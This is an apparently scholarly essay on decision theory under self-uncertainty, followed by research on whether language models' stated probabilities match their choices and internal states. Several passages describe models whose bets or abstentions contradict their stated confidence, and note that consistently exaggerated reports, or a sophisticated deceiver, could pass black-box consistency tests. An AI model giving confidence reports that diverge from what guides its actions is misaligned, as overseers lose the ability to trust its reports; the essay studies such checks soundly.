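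In Isaacs and Levinstein's other case, John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. A light flashes red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads, and otherwise green. If John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. His captors then erase his memory and run the procedure once more. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident of torture. If he pays, the red light in front of him may be rigged, so his confidence falls to somewhere between 50% and 90%. Jeffrey's rule therefore tells him to pay, though paying neither changes how the coin landed nor protects a later choice. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that these figures don't hold on some theories of how to update after memory loss.

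They take such cases to count against the ordinary versions of these decision theories, not against using better-informed credences. An agent should expect her credences conditional on a truth to be at least as accurate as her present ones, and they find it incredible that more accurate credences could be worse for making choices. But more accurate credences can lead to choices with lower utility, as someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem already thinks. The argument from Good's theorem is strongest for an agent who treats the state of the world as independent of her acts, as the agent in Savage's theory does.

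### An act whose reason the agent cannot see

A self-confident agent may have no idea why she is doing what she does. In an extreme example from Isaacs and Levinstein, she will bet her life for a nickel that her decision situation is exactly what it is. The bet is guaranteed to win, but she may well expect to die, and curse whatever made her accept. Frank Jackson held that a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind, and called for "a story from the inside of an agent".

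Isaacs and Levinstein reply that once agents are unsure of their own credences, the standard rule doesn't meet this demand either. Jane knows that the rule requires her to buy the rain bet if her credence is 0.6 and the dry bet if it is 0.4, but she can't apply it deliberately because she doesn't know which credence she has. The self-confident rule reverses the two instructions, but she can't deliberately apply it either, for the same reason. Uncertainty about options creates a worse problem. John sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to pick it up, but his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital. Picking up the money was never one of his options, whatever his credence that it was.

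The reply shows that both rules can be impossible to follow on purpose. But the forecaster who buys a rain ticket without knowing her credence in rain is still acting on that credence, while the agent who stakes her life for a nickel is acting against her own credence that she will survive. The self-confident rule is therefore stranger advice to give a person than the standard rule. The objection matters less for a designer, who wants Hal to act well and doesn't need Hal to understand why.

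Jane can refuse both bets without knowing her credence. Refusing them breaks both rules, but in every world it does better than following the standard rule.

### When an act is evidence about the agent

So far, Jane has treated buying the rain bet as something she could do in any of the four worlds. But if she knows that she buys it only when her credence is 0.6, then buying it proves that it can't pay. Jeffrey's rule evaluates an act by her credences conditional on performing it, so by that rule she should refuse the bet.

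But the refusal isn't stable. If she refuses whatever her credence is, she would buy the rain bet only by accident, and an accident might be equally likely with either credence. Buying would then give her no evidence about her credence, and the bet would look good again if her credence was 0.6. At that credence, the bet is worth its price only if she thinks she is at most 1.4 times as likely to buy it with a credence of 0.6 as with one of 0.4. So how she evaluates buying depends on what she expects to do, which is part of what she is trying to decide.

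Jeffrey's rule can also make an agent give up something she wants for no benefit. Suppose a gene always causes cancer and tends to give people a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. Half of people have the taste, and 80% of those who do have the gene, compared with 20% of everyone else. When offered a cigarette, people with the taste smoke 90% of the time and people without it 10% of the time, whether or not they have the gene.

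Susan has the taste, so smoking raises her utility by 10, and cancer lowers it by 100. She thinks the population figures apply to her, but she can't tell by introspection whether she has the taste.

| | Probability of the gene if she smokes | Probability of the gene if she abstains | Desirability of smoking | Desirability of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of her taste | 0.74 | 0.26 | −64 | −26 |
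| Certain that she has it | 0.80 | 0.80 | −70 | −80 |

If she is unsure whether she has the taste for smoking, smoking would be a sign that she has it and therefore probably the gene, so under Jeffrey's rule she should abstain. Abstaining does nothing for her health, and she misses a cigarette she would have enjoyed. If she is certain she has the taste, she is more worried about cancer, but smoking would give her no further evidence about the gene, so she smokes. Under causal decision theory, she should smoke in either case.

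### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells used this effect of self-knowledge to defend Jeffrey's rule. He argued that a gene can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, since those determine what she chooses. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps. Let T be a full description of Susan's beliefs and desires.

1. Given T, the gene makes no difference to whether she smokes: P(smokes | T and gene) = P(smokes | T and no gene).
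2. If she is certain of T, conditioning on it changes nothing, so P(smokes | gene) = P(smokes | no gene).
3. Independence works in both directions, so P(gene | smokes) = P(gene | abstains).

The name "tickle defence" comes from a thought experiment in which the agent feels a tickle in her finger exactly when the state of the world is favourable. Once she has felt it, she can learn nothing more about that state from her own act. Agents don't always have such a tickle, but Eells thought a sophisticated agent would always have a "metatickle", meaning knowledge of her own beliefs and desires.

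The second step works only if Susan is certain, or very nearly certain, of T. With the figures above, she has to be about 98% confident that she has the taste before smoking becomes the better choice. At 90%, abstaining would still be such good news about her taste that Jeffrey's rule would favour it. She would also smoke if she were 98% confident that she *lacked* the taste, because she would again learn very little from her act. Her confidence doesn't have to be correct, so the defence uses only the Confidence part of Self-Transparency, not Accuracy.

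In *Causal decision theory* (1981), Lewis granted that the defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also prescribe choices for partly rational agents. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell before they act how strong those beliefs and desires are. Susan is in the second position when she is unsure of her taste, so the defence does not help her.

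The self-confident version of Jeffrey's rule does. Susan's taste is part of her utilities, and so of her decision situation. If she conditions on that situation, she chooses as in the bottom row of the table, even though she doesn't know she belongs there. She can also work out what to do in Isaacs and Levinstein's own version of the case. There, she knows she would rather smoke than not, but doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She thinks one of these preferences is associated with a cancer-causing condition, but she can't tell which one she thinks it is. Someone offers her a Camel.

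Under Jeffrey's ordinary rule, she can't tell whether accepting would be good or bad news. The self-confident rule is easier for her to follow here, even though it seemed too remote from her point of view, because it lets her reason by cases. Whichever brand she prefers and whatever she believes about it, her act adds no information once her preferences and beliefs are held fixed, so she should smoke.

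Knowing one's desires isn't always enough for the tickle defence to work. Benya Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014) describes an artificial investor that knows its own utility function and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor's choices. She asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. Once the investor is asked, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. By Jeffrey's rule, it therefore compares losing $100 million if it pays with losing $150 million if it refuses, and it pays, though paying can't prevent a scandal.

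In this case, the evidence comes from the researcher's prediction of the choice, not from an unknown desire. A defender of Jeffrey's rule could answer that an investor that foresaw its choice would learn nothing by making it. But that answer requires the investor to know what it will do as well as what it wants.

### Deliberating towards self-knowledge

Eells didn't fully explain how an agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires. Skyrms tried to explain this by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. In Newcomb's problem, the agent begins with some credence that she will take both boxes. She then becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently has the higher desirability. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, her act gives her less evidence about the prediction.

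Suppose she starts undecided. Taking one box looks much better, so she leans towards it, and the gap between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both begins to shrink. When the gap reaches 0.001, the evidence in favour of one box is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, the amount in the transparent box, so the two acts are equally desirable. In Skyrms's model she stops there, almost certain that she will take one box but not fully decided.

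Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that the agent has no reason to stop. Her act still carries some evidence about the prediction, so she may have more to learn about her own inclinations. In Huttegger's model, the gap keeps closing even when the two acts are tied. Once it is below 0.001, taking both boxes is better. She then starts to lean toward taking both and ends up certain that she will, as causal decision theory recommends.

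Huttegger limits this result to agents who act with "integrity", meaning they base their choices only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they accept. If the agent thinks the predictor knows something about her decision-making that her own deliberation can't reveal, the gap may never become small enough, and she may still take one box.

Huttegger answers Lewis's objection by arguing that we should compare decision theories at their best and treat people's ability to apply them as a separate question. Causal decision theory also makes demands that many people can't meet, such as having credences about all the relevant causes. Following Robert Stalnaker, Huttegger adds that an agent's knowledge of her beliefs could be as unconscious as the beliefs themselves. This is a fair way to compare the theories, but it doesn't help Lewis's partly rational agent. If she still can't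 tell what she believes or wants after deliberating, following Jeffrey's rule may lead her to choose an act only because it would be good news.

Khan shows that even closing the gap completely doesn't always reconcile the two theories. In one example, Death tells Tereza, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she will die if he is in the same city. He is very good at predicting where people will be. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

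| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

By Jeffrey's rule, Tereza should stay. Either act is strong evidence that Death will be waiting for her, so she may as well save the cost of the journey. Causal decision theory gives her no stable answer, because whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer. Some causal theorists recommend using a random device that makes her flee with probability slightly below one half.

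If Tereza deliberates in Huttegger's way until her choice gives her no evidence about Death's plans, she will have the same credence *p* that he will be in Aleppo whether she stays or flees. Staying is then worth 10*p* and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*p*, so she should stay if *p* is above 0.45 and flee if it is below. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at that point, whatever the probability of the million. Tereza's better choice depends on the value *p* has at that point, and so on how her deliberation proceeds.

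Khan proves that this contrast holds for a wide class of problems with two acts and two states, and that the most direct route doesn't give Tereza a settled answer. A defender of the reconciliation would have to explain why one route is more rational than another, because otherwise Tereza could know her own mind completely and still not know whether to flee.

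## Whether stated probabilities explain choices, in people and language models

We could compare the forecaster's announcements and bets with her credence because we stipulated all three in the example. An experimenter studying real people or language models can observe only their reports and choices. If one underlying degree of belief produces both, the stated probability should help explain the choice.

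### Doubt and compressed choices in people

People often doubt that they have chosen well by their own standards. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured this doubt and compared it with what people chose. In one experiment, 500 participants valued lotteries that paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability. They named the sure payment at which they would stop preferring the lottery, then gave the percentage chance that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that figure. Enke and Graeber call the chance that it was not "cognitive uncertainty". It was above zero for 83% of the valuations.

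Participants with more of this doubt responded less to the probabilities. The table applies the average relationship in the data to a $20 prize.

| Chance of winning $20 | Average valuation with no doubt | Average valuation with 50% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.40 | $7.24 |
| 90% | $17.08 | $13.56 |

An observer who assumes that participants value money in proportion to its amount, and infers their credences from the last column, will conclude that they thought their chances were 36% and 68%. The experimenters had told them 10% and 90%. In this case, asking people what they believe is more accurate than inferring it from their choices.

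Another 500 participants saw balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated the probability that it was bag A. They then said how certain they were that their estimate was within one percentage point of the correct probability, as given by Bayes's rule. They had some doubt about 93% of their estimates. For each point of change in the correct probability, estimates moved 0.71 points when participants had no doubt and about 0.5 points when their doubt was 50%.

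The two questions measure different kinds of self-doubt. A participant who wonders whether her estimate follows Bayes's rule is like Carr's Jane, who knew her credence but not whether her evidence supported it. A participant who can't tell what a lottery is worth to her is closer to failing Self-Transparency, although she is unsure of a valuation rather than a credence.

Enke and Graeber suggest that people start from a middling answer and adjust it only part of the way, or that they sometimes answer at random. Either would push average answers towards the middle. People who reported more doubt also changed their answers more when they saw the same problem again, though the correlations were modest (0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for estimates).

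Compression grows when the problem gets harder, which a fixed attitude to risk would not explain. Some participants saw a 10% chance written as "(7 × 6/2 − 11)%". Expressions like this raised reported doubt about lotteries by 45% and compressed the valuations further. They may also have left some people unsure what the chance was, in which case the compression partly reflects their real credences. But Enke and Graeber got a similar result without the arithmetic, by drawing the chance of winning at random from a narrow range around the original figure. This raised doubt by 23%, even though it leaves the expected utility unchanged.

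### Testing a report without knowing what the agent wants

Experimenters can pay people and assume they prefer more money to less. Nobody knows what a language model values, if anything, and a promise of payment may mean nothing to it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore developed tests that work without a known utility function.

They assume only that the agent is nearly rational. It tends to choose acts with higher expected utility but needn't always choose the best one. Formally, it chooses each act *a* with a probability *q*(*a*), and these probabilities maximise

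the sum over acts of *q*(*a*) × EU(*a*), minus *C*(*q*)

Here EU is expected utility and *C* is a strictly convex function, which can represent randomness, unobserved tastes or a tendency towards some default behaviour. For one standard choice of *C*, the probability of an act is proportional to *e* raised to its expected utility. If booking a garden has expected utility 4 and booking a hall has 3, a forecaster who chose this way would book the garden 73% of the time.

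Yamin and colleagues restrict the utility function. In a diagnosis task, it can depend on the diagnosis and on whether the patient has the disease, but not on the patient's symptoms. Without this restriction, any behaviour would count as rational, because one could say the agent simply likes giving its chosen diagnosis to patients with those symptoms.

If the stated probability is the agent's belief, it should contain everything the agent knows about the disease that affects its choice. Suppose a language model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses 50 of them with it. If 25 of those 50 have the disease and only 5 of the others do, the model's choices contain information that the 30% leaves out, so the stated probability fails this *sufficiency* test. A stated probability can pass the test without being accurate. If half the patients in each group had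 the disease, the 30% would be much too low, but the choices would add no information about who was sick.

An agent could pass the sufficiency test by stating random numbers and choosing at random, so Yamin and colleagues also require choices to move with the stated probability. As the probability of disease rises, the agent should shift towards acts that are relatively better if the patient is ill. This *monotonicity* test is simple for two acts. With three, such as diagnosing the disease, ruling it out and deferring, the experimenter doesn't know how deferring ranks on this scale, so a computer searches for relative values that would make every shift go in the required direction.

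Yamin and colleagues prove that black-box data can test these two conditions and nothing more. The choices meet both if and only if some near-rational agent (allowing *C* to be convex but not strictly so) could hold the stated probabilities as beliefs and produce the same data.

They warn that a sophisticated deceiver could pass the tests, but the forecaster could pass without any sophistication. Suppose the figure she announces is always higher than her credence and rises with it, so that she announces 80% when her credence in rain is 0.6 and 90% when it is 0.75. Each announcement identifies her credence, so her choices add no information to it, and those choices shift in the right direction as the announced figure rises. The theorem then guarantees a utility function that would lead an agent who really believed the announcements to make the same choices. As before, a credence of 0.8 fits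 her choice of the garden if she values a dry party twice as much. The tests can detect that a report omits information, but not that it consistently exaggerates.

### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues used real patient records for structural heart disease and diabetes, and probability networks built by a paediatric expert for babies with fever or persistent crying. They tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. The models gave a probability in one conversation and chose whether to diagnose, rule out or defer in another.

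All 16 combinations of language model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how large the failure was, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the disease from the stated probability, then added the language model's choice and recorded how much the prediction error fell.

| Language model | Average fall in error from adding its choice |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
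| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which is fair on average, but they differ greatly between tasks. DeepSeek-R1's choices reduced the error by 22% for heart disease and not at all for crying or diabetes. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failures, as expected, because relabelling a number can't add information to it.

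The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with choices that stayed level or moved the right way, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their probabilities would be graded by squared error, a score that rewards honest reports. Llama's answers changed substantially, but the other models' answers changed about as much as they did when the question was repeated. This is weaker evidence than the same test would give about the forecaster, because nobody knows whether such a score works as an incentive for a language model.

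The sufficiency test can fail even if the model has no second, hidden belief. Suppose the model's credence varies slightly from one conversation to the next, but its number and its choice would agree perfectly within each conversation. If the experimenter takes the number from one conversation and the choice from another, she has two imperfect measurements of the model's average credence that the patient is ill. Together they predict the disease better than the number alone, so the test fails.

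### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat every answer a model gives, including its stated probability, as a noisy sign of an unobserved degree of belief. They ask whether a single degree of belief for each case can predict all the model's answers about that case.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The language models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the hidden werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale or by choosing a range. One asked for an ordinary decision, such as whether to test the patient. The other 12 gave a rule for deciding, in three forms that should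 lead to the same choice. For example:

- Act if the probability is at least 20%.
- Take a bet that gains 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.
- Treat a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder fitted a statistical model in which a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. They then used some of a language model's answers on new cases to infer its degree of belief, and predicted its other answers. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible link between belief and choice, did not detectably improve the predictions.

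For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. It was a much poorer summary of weak models' answers, which also had less in common.

A stated probability can support good predictions of this kind even if it is on the wrong scale. The forecaster who says 80% when her credence is 0.6 would be just as predictable. But because Smolin and Wilder told the models when to act, they could also check the scale. If the forecaster were told to act at 60%, she would start acting on days when she announced 80%, so the fitted threshold would be 80% rather than 60%.

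GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three forms. Gemma 3 4B's and Qwen3 32B's thresholds differed between equivalent instructions, and both models often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described a bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. The gap could also come from caution about bets, and we can't tell from a displaced threshold whether the cause is caution or exaggeration. The instructed thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, so even Terra's results don't show whether it acts on a stated 80% as if it were 80%.

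### Stated probabilities that don't add up

A model's stated probability for one event can predict choices about that event and still conflict with the probabilities the model states for related events. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that earlier models violated the probability axioms in ways that resemble human errors. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured these violations by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities.

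Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked in separate sessions for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next return falling in a certain range. In one answer set, a model gave 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next and 0.8167 to the two combined. If a ticket on an event pays $1 when the event happens and is priced at the model's probability, a trader who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination gains about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does. They limit the trader's total stake to one unit. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest amount by which some stated probability would have to change to make the whole set coherent.

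Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Linking two stocks or several days in a question made the answers less coherent, as did adding a news headline. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

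The results are less uniform for changes in belief. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated more consistently with the theorem. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) found that models updated in a nearly Bayesian way under some methods of taking in evidence, but under others seemed to use a learned shortcut that often did better on the task. Updating correctly from a poor starting model of the world can produce worse answers than a good shortcut.

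Coherence is also separate from whether stated probabilities guide choices. In the diagnosis experiments, Yamin and colleagues compared each stated probability with the weighted average of the probabilities a model gave after learning some further fact about the patient. The two should be equal, but the gaps were usually large, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't reliably do well on this one.

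### Bets against a stated probability

When the experimenter specifies the payoffs, a model's choices can directly contradict the confidence it reports. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model the current market odds and $100 of imaginary capital, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The models bet on the side favoured by their stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and some did so less than half the time.

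Inability to do the task doesn't explain the mismatch between stated confidence and bets in the stronger models. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin when the market price implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. Learning from the market price doesn't explain the mismatch either. If a model is 70% confident of an event and sees a price of 50%, moving towards the price is a reason to bet less, but the model should still bet on the same side if its credence stays above 50%. Random variation could reverse some bets when the stated confidence was close to the price, but the bets were quite stable. A model usually chose the same side whether Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its expected winnings or the logarithm of its wealth, which suggests that something other than the stated confidence was guiding it.

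In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer difficult questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining scored 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined, even at high penalties and even when explicitly instructed to use their confidence to decide. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, and its choices matched the best policy for its own confidence only 26% of the time.

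If the penalties were the models' real utilities, we would have to infer that the models were at least 99% confident of nearly every answer. More plausibly, the models were trained to answer questions, and a penalty described in a prompt did little to change that. In that case, their choices are poor evidence of their credences and don't show that their stated confidence was insincere. Wang and colleagues allow that some internal probability might match the decisions better than the stated one.

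Models sometimes do act on their estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high. An observer who saw only the bad decisions could easily mistake this overconfidence for a failure to act on beliefs.

### Training models to choose coherently

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separated these two kinds of failure in six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took 200 cases from 20 datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and education. Each model first gave a probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence along with the penalty for each kind of mistake, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

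In one case, a model must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. The model should therefore intervene if it thinks the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. When asked for a direct answer, the untrained models contradicted the probability they had just stated in between a quarter and a half of their decisions. Introducing the costs also shifted their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, though the evidence was the same.

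Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained each model to repeat the probability it had originally given and choose the act with the higher expected utility. They didn't train it on what happened to the students or patients, so the training could make its answers more consistent without making its beliefs more accurate.

Training models to write out the calculation had the larger effect. Three of these models contradicted their stated probabilities in fewer than 2% of decisions when the prompts described the costs in ways they had seen in training. Models trained to answer directly still made errors in 16% to 43% of decisions when a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, was new to them. New subject areas caused few extra decision errors, but stated probabilities shifted two to three times as much in them as in familiar areas.

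The models could also learn to recognize when no decision was justified. Some prompts replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. Before training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of direct answers. After training, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time. They were then worse at making decisions when they had all the information, so the best system usually combined two specialist models, one to spot missing costs and one to decide.

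Agreement after this training has a different explanation from agreement between separate conversations. A model that writes "12%", compares it with 9% and intervenes has used the stated probability to choose, so the number explains the choice. But an arbitrary number would explain the choice equally well if the model had written it first, so the agreement is no evidence that the number matches a belief the model already had. The evidence for such a match is that the trained models gave nearly the same number with and without the costs, although their training also rewarded this.

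### What a representation theorem would require

The theorem about near-rational agents resembles a representation theorem, since its conditions hold if and only if a certain kind of agent could have produced the data. But it starts with the stated probabilities and tests whether they could be beliefs, while Bolker's theorem derives the probabilities from preferences over a whole algebra of propositions. Each of these experiments covers only one yes-or-no event at a time and offers a few acts. None of them checks, for instance, whether a model ranks "A or B" between A and B.

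No experiment could check all of Bolker's axioms, because they concern infinitely many propositions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) instead recommends theorems that apply to finite sets of choices. One such theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers an agent who spends a budget on tickets that each pay $1 in one state of the world. It gives the exact condition under which some credences and some utility function for money explain all her purchases, assuming that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer.

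The simplest violation involves two purchases. Suppose the forecaster buys more rain tickets than dry tickets when rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 40. An extra dollar is worth no more to her in the state where she will have more money, so her credence in rain must be at least 0.6 to justify the higher price. If she also buys more dry tickets when the prices are reversed, her credence in rain must be at most 0.4, so no single credence fits both purchases.

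A test like this could also detect some false reports. If she bought more rain tickets at 60 and 40 cents but announced a 50% chance of rain, her announcement would be too low under every utility function the theorem allows. The test can detect this because the theorem assumes that a dollar has the same value to her in all weather. Yamin and colleagues make a weaker assumption, letting the value of each act depend freely on the state, so the data constrain the credence less and consistent exaggeration passes their tests. Andrews proposes using violations of such conditions to evaluate and train language models, but points out that a model could satisfy every condition and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

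### Which system has the belief

Even if a single degree of belief predicts a language model's answers well, we can still ask whether the model believes anything. Interpretationists think that belief requires little or nothing more than this kind of predictive success. Smolin and Wilder report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This is close to constructivism about credence, which also makes an agent's beliefs depend on what best represents its behaviour.

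On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results are strong evidence that the most capable models have beliefs about kidney disease and werewolves, and weaker evidence for Gemma 3 4B. Smolin and Wilder don't endorse the definition, and say that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models believe anything. Like constructivism, the definition leaves open which beliefs a model has when two combinations of belief and desire predict equally well, as they do for the exaggerating forecaster.

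Interpretationists also have to say whether they are interpreting the trained model, a single conversation with it, or a persona it adopts in many conversations. Suppose the model would pay 60 cents for a rain ticket in one conversation and 45 cents for a dry ticket in another, the prices that exposed the forecaster to a sure loss. If the beliefs belong to the trained model, it is incoherent, but if each conversation has its own beliefs, the two merely disagree, as two people might.

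This affects how we should read the evidence of incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a new session, so their trader exploits disagreements between sessions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from different conversations often broke the probability axioms, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. This seems to favour treating each conversation, rather than the model, as the believer, although a model can also read its earlier answers in a dialogue and make the next one fit, as a person could with made-up numbers.

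Smolin and Wilder looked directly for differences between conversations by having Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about the same case several times, then sampling several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers also generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, though answers that followed different reasoning still usually predicted one another better than chance. So the trained model seems to start each conversation with a tendency towards certain beliefs, and its reasoning then moves it to a more definite belief.

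Andrews recommends giving the model one persona for each set of questions and testing coherence only within that persona, since a model asked to play an optimist and a pessimist should give different probabilities. But if an experimenter may assign a new persona to every conflicting answer, no answers could count as incoherent. Researchers could limit this problem by using Smolin and Wilder's method to test whether a model's answers in one persona predict its choices in another, but Smolin and Wilder varied only the reasoning, not the persona.

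## Whether language models' confidence reports track an internal state

A language model might say it is 80% confident of an answer and then bet as someone with that credence would. A single state inside the model might have produced both the number and the bet, or the model might have used the question to work out each one separately. Researchers can't always tell which happened from the model's outputs alone. When a model's weights are public, they can also record its activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text, then change them and see whether the report changes.

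### What makes a report introspective

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply this definition to two reports by Google's Gemini models.

In the first case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They don't count this account as introspection because Gemini was most plausibly imitating accounts by human writers in its training data.

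The second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The user chooses it for each conversation, so Gemini couldn't have learned its value in training. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether the temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high one, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". Gemini was sometimes wrong, but here the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn led to the report. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

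But anyone who read the sentence could have made the same judgement. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two stricter conditions. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second requires the model to represent its own representations, as in "I guessed that answer", and not merely be affected by them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large might always be right, but it would fail the second condition.

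The forecaster could satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition by inferring from her past bets that her credence in rain is 0.6. Her report would be true and would depend on her credence. But a neighbour with records of those bets could make the same inference, so her report would add no information beyond the bets.

Whether a model's confidence reports are calibrated is a separate question from whether they track an internal state. Suppose a model answers 80% of geography questions and 40% of chemistry questions correctly. If it reports 80% confidence in every geography answer and 40% in every chemistry answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but it only has to recognise the subject to do this. If instead its credence in every answer is 0.9, and that credence causes it to report 90% confidence, its reports are introspective but badly calibrated.

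### Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does

One test for privileged access is whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, given only the question. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen did better, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects.

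A small model trained on records of eight models' past answers could predict the accuracy of a ninth, Qwen3 32B, with an average calibration error of 2.9 percentage points. The error was 7.3 points for confidence taken from Qwen3 32B's own output probabilities. An outside predictor trained on other models' past answers can therefore be better calibrated about a model's accuracy than the model's own output probabilities are.

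Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons like the first one can hide privileged knowledge. The models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too. They therefore trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a model's success from its own activations or from another model's, and compared them on questions that only one of the two models got right. On factual questions, the model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics they gave no such advantage. The researchers think the results differ because factual recall depends on what each model has memorised.

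These probes read the activations directly. Their advantage shows that a model contains some information about its own accuracy that other models lack, but the model may not use that information when someone asks how confident it is.

### How a model produces a stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might have done so already. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by showing Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, then a line break, then a request for its confidence. The model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. Three kinds of intervention showed that these activations nevertheless affect the report:

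- *Steering.* They added a vector to the activations at the line break, calculated from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. This raised the stated confidence, and the opposite vector lowered it. Steering at the next position in the text had no effect.
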